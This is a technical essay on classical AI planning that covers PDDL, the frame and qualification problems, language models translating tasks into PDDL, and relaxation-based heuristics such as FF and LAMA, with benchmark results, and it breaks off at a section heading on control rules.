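Five planners entered the first International Planning Competition, held in Pittsburgh in 1998. The track for basic STRIPS actions had 140 problems in its opening round, and no planner solved 52 of them. HSP solved 82, and the other three planners in the track solved 63 or 64 each. The entrants had two or three days to tune their programs during this round. They then ran the programs on a smaller set of problems without further tuning. IPP solved the most of these, 11, while HSP solved 9, and STAN was the fastest on the problems it solved. The organisers did not name an overall winner because the ranking depended on whether they counted problems solved, speed or length of plan.

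PDDL already had more features than most planners could handle, so a domain file declares which features it requires, and a planner can skip the domains it does not support. One optional feature is the conditional effect. In the manual's example, moving a briefcase also moves whatever is inside it, and the task is to take a dictionary to work while leaving a paycheck at home. The Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* notes that most planners support only the STRIPS subset or a small extension of it.

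Later competitions changed the language. For 2000, Fahiem Bacchus removed unused features such as hierarchical actions, according to the International Planning Competition's *PDDL papers* page. For 2002, Maria Fox and Derek Long added numbers and time. The original PDDL had a form of numerical variable, but nobody had used it, according to the competition's *PDDL2.1* page. With these additions, a delivery domain can track the fuel in each truck, give each drive a duration, and let two trucks drive at once. PDDL3, created for the 2006 competition, added preferences, which are goals that a plan may leave unmet at a penalty. For example, a user can require the delivery of one package and prefer, but not require, the delivery of another.

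### Grounding

The actions in a domain file are templates. Before searching, most planners ground them, which means replacing the variables with objects in every possible way. This produces a list of specific facts and actions, and the planner can apply the next-state formula to them directly.

In the delivery task, "drive" has nine possible combinations of one truck, three starting towns and three destinations. "Load" and "unload" have three each, for a total of 15. The planner can discard the five drives between towns that no road joins, which leaves ten ground actions.

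The number of ground actions grows quickly with the number of objects. With 10 trucks, 100 towns and 1,000 packages, there are 1,000 × 10 × 100 = one million ways to fill in "load" and another million for "unload". Doubling the trucks, towns and packages multiplies both figures by eight. In general, an action with k parameters and n possible objects for each has n^k ground versions. The domain file stays the same length as objects are added, so a short file can produce a list of ground actions too long to store.

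### Physics without advice

Ghallab and colleagues designed PDDL to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do. They deliberately left out any standard way to guide a planner's search, such as advice about which actions to use for which goals, and admitted that this gave the notation an "almost perverse aura of neutrality". They expected almost every planner to need some advice, but of different kinds, so their manual suggests a marker for attaching advice to any expression, which other planners can ignore. In the briefcase domain, for example, a user could mark the arrival of an object at its destination as the main effect of moving the briefcase, and its absence from the old location as a side effect. The planner would then move the briefcase to bring an object to a place, but not merely to remove an object from a place.

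PDDL cannot stop people from writing advice as if it were a physical constraint. For example, the rule "Never unload a package except at its destination" needs only a new predicate, an extra precondition on "unload", and a line in the initial state that gives package1's destination as C. This is valid PDDL, and any planner will benefit from the smaller search. But the domain file now forbids something that a real truck could do. If the user changes only the goal, so that the package must be at B, the planner will correctly report that no plan exists.

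## The frame and qualification problems

STRIPS and PDDL descriptions stay short because the planner assumes that an action changes only what its description lists. Ordinary logic lacks this assumption, so researchers who wanted programs to reason about actions in logic had to find another way to express it.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met the difficulty while designing a formal language for programs like the advice taker. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) divided building an intelligent program into two parts. The epistemological part is to represent the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the facts. The heuristic part is to find that solution. They thought most research so far had gone into the heuristic part, and they wrote only about the epistemological part. To separate the two, they imagined a "Missouri program",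 with the motto "Show me", that never searches for a proof and only checks the steps a person gives it. Even this program needs a description of the world from which the right conclusions follow.

### The situation calculus

Their language is the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can write one out in full, so a description gives only some facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value depends on the situation. For example, truck-at(A, s) is true if the truck is at A in situation s. McCarthy and Hayes wrote result(p, σ, s) for the situation that follows when person p carries out action σ in situation s. The delivery task has only one agent, so result(a, s) is enough. Two of its axioms are:

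```
truck-at(A, s) and package-at(A, s)  →  in-truck(result(load-at-A, s))
truck-at(A, s)  →  truck-at(B, result(drive-A-to-B, s))
```

An attempt to prove that the six-step plan works stops after one step. The truck and the package are both at A in the initial situation s0, so the package is in the truck in s1 = result(load-at-A, s0). The next step is to drive to B, which requires truck-at(A, s1). The axioms place the truck at A in s0, but they don't rule out that loading the package moved the truck.

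McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem with a plan for a telephone call, in which p looks up q's number and dials it. Their seven premises stated, among other things, that q is at home and that p has a telephone. They still could not prove that a conversation would follow, because the premises did not rule out q leaving home, or p losing the telephone, while p looked up the number. They repaired the proof by adding that looking up a number changes neither fact, and called such additions "quite ad hoc".

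Statements of this kind are frame axioms. The delivery task has 10 actions and 7 facts, which makes 70 action-fact pairs. Each action changes two facts, so 20 pairs involve a change, and the other 50 each need a frame axiom. One of them is "the package is in the truck after a drive from A to B if and only if it was in the truck before". The proof of the six-step plan uses only six of the 50, but nobody can tell which six without knowing the plan. With ten packages, there are 64 actions and 43 facts, which require 2,624 frame axioms.

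Axioms with variables, like PDDL's action templates, reduce the number of axioms needed, but it still grows with the number of kinds of action times the number of kinds of fact. McCarthy and Hayes gave the general figure as mn conditions for n actions and m fluents, and named the difficulty the frame problem. One remedy they sketched was to attach the fluents to a "frame" and state only which ones an action changes, presuming the rest stay the same.

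STRIPS does this in its code, so a person has to write only the 20 changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, Drew McDermott later called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. It works well if the planner has a full list of what is true. A logical reasoner should also be able to use general laws and partial information, such as "the package is at B or at C", so researchers wanted to express the same assumption within logic.

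### Defaults and the Yale shooting problem

The obvious candidate was a default rule that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this rule because it is monotonic, meaning that a new axiom never removes an old conclusion. A default conclusion must be withdrawn when new information contradicts it. For example, moving an object normally leaves its colour unchanged, but not if someone moves it into a pot of paint.

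By 1980, researchers had developed nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. Raymond Reiter's default logic has rules of the form "believe this if it is consistent with everything else". In McCarthy's circumscription, a chosen property, such as being abnormal, applies only where the axioms require it to. Many researchers expected these logics to solve the frame problem.

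Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried them on a very short story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. The axioms are:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, the person is dead after a shot, and the shot is abnormal with respect to the person being alive.
4. If a fact is true, and an event is not abnormal with respect to it, the fact is still true after the event.

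The logic then assumes no more abnormality than it has to. The expected conclusion is that the person dies, but two outcomes satisfy the axioms equally well:

| Outcome | After loading | After waiting | After the shot | The only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | The shot ends the person's life |
| Unexpected | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | The wait unloads the gun |

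Each outcome contains one abnormality, and an outcome with no abnormalities is impossible, so neither is preferred. Under circumscription, a conclusion follows only if it is true in both outcomes. It therefore follows that the person is alive after the wait, but not that the shot kills the person.

Default logic fails in the same way, although it needs only one default rule, "assume that an event is not abnormal". The result depends on where the reasoner applies the rule first. If it works forwards, it assumes that the gun stays loaded during the wait and concludes that the person dies. If it works backwards, it assumes that the person survives the shot, and concludes that the gun must have become unloaded during the wait. Applying the rule at one point in the story prevents its use at another, and nothing in the logic gives priority to the earlier point.

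Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the outcome in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which gives the expected answer. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that it could express such a preference. Hanks and McDermott were not satisfied with either repair, noting that if years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. They also objected that the preference for late abnormalities was now the real theory, and that someone had to find and justify it separately for each kind of problem. They concluded that the logics were "inherently incapable" of this kind of reasoning. A reviewer of their later article, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, thought the axioms described the story badly and the conclusion was "at best, unproved".

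### One axiom per fact

A solution without defaults came from Reiter himself. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, replaced the frame axioms with successor-state axioms, one for each fact. For a possible action a, the general form is:

```
F is true after a  ↔  a makes F true,
                      or F was true before and a does not make F false
```

In the delivery task, the package is in the truck after an action if and only if either the action was a load, or the package was already in the truck and the action was not an unload. Driving from A to B is not an unload, so the package stays in the truck. This conclusion and all the other frame axioms follow by ordinary deduction, provided the description also states that the ten actions are distinct. Seven successor-state axioms replace the 20 effects and 50 frame axioms, and a simple procedure can produce these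 seven axioms from the list of effects.

The same form gives the expected answer in the shooting story. The gun is loaded after an event if the event loaded it, or if it was already loaded and the event did not unload it. Waiting is not listed among the events that unload a gun, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills the person.

This works because whoever writes the description guarantees that the list is complete. Schubert notes in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* that Reiter's method covers cases where the known effects include every way a fact can change. *Explaining Explanation Closure* (1996) adds that the method is limited to actions with one certain result. Reiter had included the word "sometimes" in his subtitle. Brachman and Levesque's lecture slides on knowledge representation (2005) list what the basic situation calculus leaves out, including the duration of actions,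 simultaneous actions, continuous movement, and unnamed events.

### Missing preconditions and indirect effects

A description also has to state when an action will work. In the delivery task, the truck only has to be at A to drive to B. A real truck also needs fuel, a driver, four good tyres and an open road. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven things that could spoil the telephone call, among them a torn-out page, a blind caller, a misprinted number and a sudden illness at the other end. They could add a condition to exclude each one, but they could always think of more.

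This is the qualification problem. Listing more conditions does not solve it and makes the solver's work harder, because the solver has to establish every condition before it can conclude that the plan will work. McCarthy and Hayes suggested an operator, "normally", that would let a program conclude that the call will probably succeed unless its facts included an obstacle. They warned that the idea was very tentative. A PDDL planner treats the listed preconditions as sufficient, and the plan fails if the truck has a flat tyre. Shakey's monitor dealt with such failures after they happened, by checking the facts and planning again.

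Indirect effects cause the ramification problem. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too. The delivery task avoids this problem by not recording which town the package is in while it is in the truck. Suppose the description did record the package's town, and included a law that anything in the truck is wherever the truck is. After the truck drives from A to B, the package could have moved to B with it, which changes the package's town, or dropped out and stayed at A, which changes whether it is in the truck. A rule that minimises change allows both outcomes, because neither set of changes contains the other.

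A person can avoid the ambiguity by writing the package's movement into the drive action, as the briefcase example in the PDDL manual does with a conditional effect. Researchers have also found ways to compile some laws of this kind into successor-state axioms automatically. Both methods again rely on someone having thought of every cause.

### The philosophers' frame problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". This applies only to the logical problem of stating an action's effects without also stating everything the action leaves unchanged. Philosophers have also used the name for a wider question. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true as it acts, and in 1983 Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs to reconsider.

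A robot with as many beliefs as a person has would take far too long to check them all after each movement. It would have to check only the relevant ones, and relevance depends on the task. Taking the cup from the cupboard matters for making tea because the robot can now fill the cup, and for cleaning the cupboard because the shelf is now clear. Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising the context would themselves need a wider context, and so on without end. Fodor held that anything could turn out to be relevant, and compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

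One answer is that people overlook consequences too, so a program need not find them all. Fodor replied that this does not settle where the program should stop looking. Another answer is that the philosophers are discussing a different problem. Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998) describes their objections to computational models of mind as "merely superficially related" to the original one.

For classical planners, Lormand's answer seems right. A planner with seven facts can check all seven, but only because a person has already decided which seven matter. Fodor's "fridgeon" example shows how much depends on this choice. Every particle in the universe is defined as a fridgeon whenever Fodor's fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle. A single logical axiom can describe the whole effect. But the idea that actions leave most things unchanged holds only if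 the person, who makes this choice for the solver, chooses the facts sensibly.

### Language models as authors

Language models can now write much of the description. For example, a model can turn the request "take the package to C and bring the truck back" into PDDL. If it leaves the truck's return out of the goal, the planner will find a correct four-step plan for the wrong task. A syntax check will not detect the mistake, because the PDDL can still be valid.

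Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) found in *Planetarium* that 94.4% of GPT-4o's descriptions of planning problems looked valid, but only 24.8% had the correct meaning. Their benchmark covers three simple domains, including block stacking.

The strongest models have since closed most of this gap. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave models a correct domain file and a description in English, and asked for the problem file. A parser, a planner and a language model acting as critic checked each attempt, and the model could make up to two repairs. To test meaning, Rosa and colleagues used Planetarium's method, which turns the problem file and a reference file into graphs and checks whether they are equivalent. The final results on about 60 Planetarium problems were:

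| Model | Parses, no example given | Correct meaning, no example given | Parses, one example given | Correct meaning, one example given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 27% | 97% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These problems are small, averaging about eight objects, and much of the English was already structured much like PDDL. The errors included missing or wrong facts in the initial state. Descriptions with numbers and durations also led to errors such as omitting a starting quantity or the metric to minimise. For those descriptions, Opus 4.7's files matched the reference file in only about a quarter of cases, although nearly all parsed and led to valid plans. The true error rate is probably much lower than this suggests, because different files can describe the same task, and Rosa and colleagues had no way to check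 for that in this kind of problem.

Goals written by ordinary users lead to another kind of error. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, most of whom had never used PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the domain provided, and the correct response was to say so. Six models from 2025 were right 92% to 96% of the time and made one syntax error between them in 540 responses. The most common mistake, made 18 times, was to write a PDDL goal when none could express the request. In the delivery task, a similar mistake would be to translate "get the package to C before noon" as "package at C", because the domain has no clock.

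Writing the domain file as well is harder, because the model has to work out the preconditions and effects. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, gave models a short description of each task and the names of its actions, along with tools for checking syntax, running a planner and reviewing the plan. They then ran the final plan in a separate simulator, on 106 problems from four domains:

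| Model | Invalid syntax | No plan found | Plan fails | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31b | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

A typical failure occurred in a domain where a robot moves coloured rings between pegs. The task description does not mention that a ring cannot move while another ring lies on top of it, and the language models often left out this precondition, which is an instance of the qualification problem. When DeepSeek also had to check its own plans against the task description for violations of unstated constraints like this one, its success in this domain rose from 40% to 93%. A working plan does not prove that the model's description of the domain is correct, because a missing precondition does no harm until a plan violates it.

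Outside benchmarks, there is usually nothing to check a description's meaning against. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that current tests need a correct specification or a correct record of behaviour, and a new domain has neither. A language model can review the description, but Rosa and colleagues' main experiments, which used GPT-4.1-mini as the critic, suggest that it is not yet dependable. They checked 24 of the model's judgements by hand and agreed with 13. In the other 11, it had accepted three wrong descriptions and rejected eight correct ones.

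## Heuristics computed from the problem description

A planner with a correct problem description still needs guidance on where to search. People gave GPS this guidance as a ranked list of differences. Since the late 1990s, most successful planners have computed it themselves by solving an easier version of the problem, called a relaxation, and using the answer to guide the search on the original problem. For example, straight-line distance on a road map is the length of the shortest trip for a traveller who can ignore the roads.

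### Dropping preconditions

An early planner of this kind was ABSTRIPS, which Sacerdoti built on top of STRIPS. It gives every precondition a number, called its criticality. It first plans with only the most critical preconditions, then restores the next most critical ones and adds any steps needed to satisfy them, and continues until it has restored all the preconditions.

Suppose ABSTRIPS treats the truck's position as a detail in the delivery task. Loading at A and unloading at C is then a complete plan, because nothing requires the truck to be in the right town. When ABSTRIPS restores the truck's position, it has to insert two drives before the unloading and two more at the end to bring the truck home, which gives the usual six-step plan.

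Some of this guidance came from a person, who gave ABSTRIPS a rough ranking of the predicates, which the program then adjusted. It gave the highest criticality to preconditions that no action can change, such as a road between two towns. It treated a precondition as a detail if a short plan could achieve it once the more critical ones were true.

ABSTRIPS used the simplified plan as a skeleton for the real one. Later planners mostly use only the simplified plan's cost, as the estimate h in greedy best-first search or A*.

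### Ignoring deletions

The most influential relaxation keeps every precondition but removes the delete lists. An action (pre, add, del) becomes (pre, add, ∅), and the next state is s′ = s ∪ add(a), so true facts never become false. For example, after a truck drives from A to B, it is in both towns. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, credits the idea to Drew McDermott and to Bonet, Loerincs and Geffner, who proposed it independently in 1996 and 1997.

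A plan that works under this relaxation is called a relaxed plan. The delivery task has a relaxed plan with four steps: load at A, drive to B, drive to C, unload. It doesn't include a drive home because the truck still counts as being at A.

The heuristic h+(s) is the cost of the lowest-cost relaxed plan from a state s. It never exceeds the true cost, because every real plan is also a relaxed plan, so A* with h+ always finds an optimal plan. At the start of the delivery task, h+ is 4 and the true cost is 6. A* with h+ expands 7 or 8 states, depending on how it breaks ties, compared with 11 when h = 0. Greedy best-first search with h+ expands only the 6 states along the plan.

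Computing h+ is NP-hard. A planner needs an estimate for every state it generates, often many thousands, so it has to approximate h+.

### Three approximations

Two of the approximations start by giving each fact f a cost, which estimates how hard it is to make f true from the state s:

```
cost(f) = 0                                if f is true in s
cost(f) = the minimum, over all actions a that add f, of
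          c(a) + cost(preconditions of a)  otherwise
```

Here c(a) is the cost of the action itself. An action can have several preconditions, so the formula also needs a cost for a set of facts. The heuristic h-add takes the sum of their costs, and h-max takes the highest. The estimate for the state is the cost of the set of goal facts G:

```
h-add(s) = sum of cost(g) over all g in G
h-max(s) = maximum of cost(g) over all g in G
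```

For the start of the delivery task, the costs are:

| Fact | Cheapest way to achieve it | Cost under h-add | Cost under h-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at A | already true | 0 | 0 |
| Package at A | already true | 0 | 0 |
| Truck at B | drive from A | 1 | 1 |
| Truck at C | drive from B | 2 | 2 |
| Package in truck | load at A | 1 | 1 |
| Package at B | unload at B | 1 + (1 + 1) = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
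| Package at C | unload at C | 1 + (1 + 2) = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The goal facts are "package at C" and "truck at A", so h-add is 4 + 0 = 4 and h-max is 3.

Summing treats each fact as if it had to be achieved separately. If ten packages need the same drive, h-add counts the drive ten times. The planner FF (Fast-Forward) avoids this by constructing a relaxed plan. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes two passes. The first pass works forwards, recording which facts can become true after one round of relaxed actions, after two rounds, and so on, until all the goals have appeared. The second pass works backwards, picking an action for each goal, then one for each of that action's preconditions, until it reaches facts that are already true. Because relaxed actions delete nothing, no choice of action can spoil another, so FF never has to undo a choice and the computation takes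 polynomial time.

A common later version, which *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) sets out, uses the costs from h-add to pick the actions. If best(f) is the action that gives f its lowest cost, then:

```
RelaxedPlan(s, F) = for each fact f in F that is false in s:
                    best(f), together with
                    RelaxedPlan(s, preconditions of best(f))

h-FF(s) = total cost of the distinct actions in RelaxedPlan(s, G)
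```

In the delivery task, the backward pass starts with "package at C" and picks unloading at C. This needs the package in the truck and the truck at C, which lead to loading at A and the two drives. So h-FF is 4, the same as h+. The estimates differ more on other versions of the task:

| | One package to C, truck back at A | Ten packages to C, truck back at A | One package to B, truck to C |
|---|---|---|---|
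| True cost | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| h+ | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| h-FF | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| h-add | 4 | 40 | 5 |
| h-max | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Like h+, h-max never overestimates, so A* can use it to find an optimal plan. But it counts only the hardest goal, so delivering ten packages appears no harder than delivering one. Both h-add and h-FF can overestimate, which makes them unsuitable when the plan must be optimal. Planners that don't need an optimal plan use them because they are more informative than h-max.

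### Landmarks and pattern databases

A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan. A planner can find many landmarks by working back from the goal. In the delivery task, "package at C" is a landmark because it is a goal. The only action that adds it is unloading at C, so the preconditions of that action, "truck at C" and "package in truck", are landmarks too. The truck can reach C only from B, so "truck at B" is also a landmark. The number of landmarks the plan has not yet reached, in this case 4, serves as an estimate of the distance to the goal.

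Pattern databases came from work on sliding-tile puzzles in the 1990s, and Stefan Edelkamp applied them to planning in 2001. The planner keeps a few parts of the problem, ignores the rest, and computes the exact distance to the goal from every state of this smaller problem. It stores the distances in a table, so it only has to look them up during the search.

The ten-package task shows how well this can work. One table covers the truck and the first package. It has 3 × 4 = 12 entries, and the entry for the start is 6, including the drive home. Each of the other nine packages has its own table, which ignores the truck. Each of these tables has four entries, and the entry for the start is 2, for one load and one unload. No action changes anything in more than one table, so the planner can add the ten numbers without overestimating the cost. The sum is 6 + 9 × 2 = 24, exactly the true cost,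 from 48 stored entries in a problem with three million states. The estimate depends on what the tables cover. With a separate table for every package and none for the truck, the sum would be only 20.

### From HSP to LAMA

HSP solved the most problems in the opening round of the 1998 competition. It used h-add with hill climbing, which repeatedly moves to the neighbouring state with the best estimate. FF won a top award at the next competition, in 2000. It checks every state one step from its current state, then two steps, and so on, until it finds one with a lower estimate. It moves there and never goes back. If this fails, FF starts again with a best-first search.

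FF also uses the relaxed plan to limit its choice of actions. It tries only "helpful" actions, those that achieve something the relaxed plan needs in its first round. On one large problem in the Schedule domain, where a planner assigns objects to machines, FF examined 637 states. Those states had 523,030 successors, of which FF considered 7,663 helpful.

This pruning may have contributed more to FF's speed than the better estimate. Hoffmann and Nebel built eight versions of the planner by switching the estimate, search method and pruning on and off separately, and ran them on 939 problems with a limit of 150 seconds each. In Logistics, a delivery domain with trucks and aeroplanes, their imitation of HSP averaged 79 seconds. Switching only to FF's estimate raised the average to 102 seconds, while keeping HSP's estimate and adding FF's search and pruning lowered it to 10. Pruning hurt performance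 in a few domains. In Briefcaseworld, the versions with pruning solved nothing within the limit, while the imitation of HSP averaged 16 seconds.

By the 2004 competition, 12 of the 13 planners that did not guarantee optimal plans used estimates based on relaxed plans. Malte Helmert's Fast Downward, one of the two winners, describes a state by variables that can each take several values, such as the truck's location. It estimates the cost of changing each variable from the other variables it depends on. A version of the planner combined this estimate with FF's. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) explains that FF's heuristic can also bias the planner's choice of actions.

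Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal built LAMA on Fast Downward and added a count of landmarks to FF's heuristic. LAMA won its track at the International Planning Competition in 2008, and a revised version won in 2011. In 2023, LAMA still ranked fourth of 22 in the track for plan quality and outperformed every entrant in the track for speed.

Results from different years are hard to compare because the problems and computers changed. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore reran 29 planners on modern computers, with 30 minutes per problem. The problems came from 42 domains and were sized to challenge current planners. The table gives the number solved, grouped by when each domain first appeared in the competition.

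| Planner | Domains from 1998–2000 | Domains from 2002–2006 | Domains from 2008–2018 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP (1998) | 7 | 9 | 21 | 37 |
| FF (2000) | 130 | 172 | 235 | 537 |
| Fast Downward (2004) | 106 | 156 | 117 | 379 |
| LAMA (2011) | 142 | 230 | 409 | 781 |
| Levitron (2023) | 167 | 273 | 513 | 953 |

Three-quarters of the problems FF solved belong to domains added to the competition after FF entered it. Lequen and colleagues changed old planners only as needed to run them on current systems and inputs, so nobody had given FF knowledge about the new domains. On the domains from 2008, FF solved one more problem than the 2008 version of LAMA.

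### Where the relaxation misleads

Why a relaxation this crude works so often was unclear for several years. Hoffmann studied 30 benchmark domains, including all those from the first four competitions, and proved what a search guided by h+ would meet in each. Three kinds of difficulty matter:

- **Bench.** The estimate stays the same over a group of neighbouring states, so it gives no direction, but the search can leave without passing through a worse one.
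- **Local minimum.** Every way forward first leads to a state with a worse estimate.
- **Unrecognised dead end.** The goal is out of reach, but a relaxed plan still exists.

The delivery task has a bench, since h+ goes 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 along the six-step plan. Driving the loaded truck from A to C does not lower h+, because each drive towards C removes one step from the relaxed plan and adds one for the return trip. The search therefore has to look past both drives to find a state with a lower value. Hoffmann showed that in simple transport domains with two-way roads, a bench is never longer than the greatest distance between two places on the map.

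A small blocks problem has a local minimum under h+. Block B is on block A, a robot arm is holding block C, and the goal is B on the table with C on B. The arm has to put C down, move B to the table, then pick C up and put it on B. The relaxed plan takes only three steps. It puts C on B immediately and can still move B afterwards, because the fact that B's top is clear is never deleted. Putting C down, the correct first move, raises h+ from 3 to 4, so it appears to lead away from the goal.

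Hoffmann found 24 domains without unrecognised dead ends. In 17 of these, a search can escape any local minimum within a fixed number of steps, however large the problem, and 13 have no local minima at all. In 12 of the 17, the number of steps needed to escape a bench is also bounded. If FF could compute h+ exactly, its search would take polynomial time in those 12 domains. When Hoffmann tested FF's actual estimate on states sampled from random problems, it mostly kept these properties. The exceptions were Grid, where a robot carries keys through locked positions, and the Tower of Hanoi.

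This explains FF's success, but it also shows how easy the benchmarks were. In the same 12 domains, there is a fixed limit on how far the search must look ahead even if the heuristic only counts unmet goals. These limits are less useful, because a search in Logistics may have to look 12 steps ahead with the goal count but at most 2 with h+. Hoffmann and Nebel had already observed that a plan, though not necessarily a short one, could be found in polynomial time in almost every benchmark domain.

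Resources cause the worst failures. If every drive in the delivery task uses one unit of fuel, the truck in the relaxation still has that unit after using it, so a truck with one unit left appears able to drive for ever. In the Mystery domain from the 1998 competition, a delivery problem with limited fuel, FF failed on four problems that McDermott's planner Unpop solved. FF also did badly on random satisfiability problems written as planning tasks, where each action permanently sets a variable. Its estimate reflected only the number of variables left to set, not the conflicts between them.

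The relaxation fails in a domain called Spanner. An agent walks down a one-way corridor towards a gate, where it has to tighten some nuts. Spanners lie along the way, and each works only once, so the agent must pick up enough of them before moving on. In the relaxation, a spanner never wears out, so one seems enough for all the nuts. An agent guided by the relaxation can therefore reach the gate with too few spanners and be unable to go back for more.

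Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, tested six domain-independent heuristics, including h-FF, h-add, a landmark count and a count of unmet goals, on 90 Spanner problems. Each heuristic solved 30 problems, the same number as a search with no heuristic in a slower planner. A heuristic that a language model wrote for Spanner solved 70.

Planners cannot easily detect in advance whether a relaxation will mislead them. Hoffmann tried to automate his analysis of local minima, but the program could prove their absence only in very simple domains and in tiny Logistics problems with one truck and one package. The proofs for the other domains had to be done by hand.

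### Can a search make its own heuristics?

In 2022, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth based a general argument on problem relaxation. Efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics are usually specialised. In his example, straight-line distance helps with planning a road trip but not with moderating an online debate. A search that can take on many goals would therefore seem to need a new set of heuristics for each.

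Wentworth argues that a search can generate heuristics. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store can first consider only when there is time to go, and leave the petrol and the frozen food for later. Someone in a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit. Both use the same method, which is to drop some constraints and solve the remaining problem. Wentworth calls this an existence proof that general methods for producing heuristics are possible. With such methods, a search can be efficient and "retargetable", able to accept any goal from a wide class. He adds that heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal, because constraints such as a shortage of time affect most goals a person might have. He also used the argument to predict that trained machine-learning systems would come to contain searches of this kind, a further claim that evidence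 from planners does not test.

Results in planning support the existence claim well. FF computes a heuristic for any goal in any domain it can read, and it solved hundreds of problems in domains its developers had never seen. It has also worked outside the competitions. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014) describes a planner for business processes at the software company SAP. Some actions there have several possible outcomes, so the planner treats each outcome as a separate action it can choose, then runs FF's heuristic "off-the-shelf".

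A relaxation always produces an estimate, but this does not guarantee an efficient search. In Spanner the estimate was useless, and A* can need an exponentially large search even when its estimates are nearly perfect. Wentworth did not claim that a general search must solve every problem, but the existence proof covers only environments where the ignored constraints do little harm. Hoffmann's results suggest that the early benchmarks contained an unusually large share of these environments.

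Wentworth's point about environments and goals is partly right. The fact costs used by h-add and h-max depend on the state and the actions, and the planner uses the goal only at the end. If the goal changes to having the package at B and the truck at C, the planner can reuse the whole cost table and add the entries for those two facts, 3 + 2 = 5. Pattern databases store distances to one goal, so the planner has to rebuild them when the goal changes. A heuristic's accuracy can also depend on the goal. If the delivery task required only that the package be at C, h+ would be exactly right, with 4 steps. When the truck must also return, h+ is 2 steps too low.

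People also had to think of ignoring delete lists, and they chose the details by experiment. Hoffmann and Nebel acknowledge that testing FF on benchmarks during development biased it towards those benchmarks, and they name eight domains they used this way. But GPS needed much more from people for each new subject. Hoffmann and Nebel made their choices for FF once, and the later domains needed only a description in PDDL.

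Language models can now make some of these choices too. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, had three models repeatedly rewrite a heuristic's C++ code. An automatic process ran each new version on 100 training problems from ten domains and kept the best of several types, from fast but crude to slow but well informed. A run of 320 rounds cost between about $16 and $33. On eight domains not used in training, the best evolved heuristic solved more problems than any hand-made heuristic in the comparison when all used the same greedy search.

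Starting from a heuristic with almost no information led to better results than starting from FF's, even when the final program was a variant of FF. The models' training data very probably included descriptions of FF, so the result is only weak evidence that they could have produced the delete relaxation independently. People also wrote the training domains and decided how to score the results. But no person designed the winning heuristic, and it works from the problem description alone, as FF's does.

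## Domain knowledge from experts, training and language models

FF and LAMA compute all their guidance from the problem description. People who know a domain can often give a planner better guidance, but someone has to write it for each domain.

### Feigenbaum's thesis

In 1977, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum argued that the power of a problem-solving program comes mainly from its knowledge of the subject and only secondarily from its method of inference. His evidence came from expert systems, programs that hold specialists' knowledge as rules. DENDRAL, a project that he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began at Stanford in 1965, worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra. Like Newell and Simon's problem solvers, it generated candidates and tested them, but it also used chemists' rules about how molecules break apart to discard whole classes of structure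 without generating them. MYCIN, a later Stanford program, recommended treatments for bacterial infections using several hundred rules that physicians helped write. It used a simple method of inference, starting from a possible conclusion and working back to the evidence.

The usual reply is that someone has to rebuild this knowledge for every new subject. Stanford researchers took the medical rules out of MYCIN and called the remainder EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". It was a general engine for giving advice, but it needed new rules for each subject, such as those another team wrote for interpreting lung function tests. Feigenbaum himself regarded extracting knowledge from specialists as the bottleneck.

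The thesis and the reply are compatible, since knowledge can be both powerful and hard to acquire. Planning is a good field for measuring how much domain knowledge helps, because planners with and without it can attempt the same problems.

### Control rules in temporal logic

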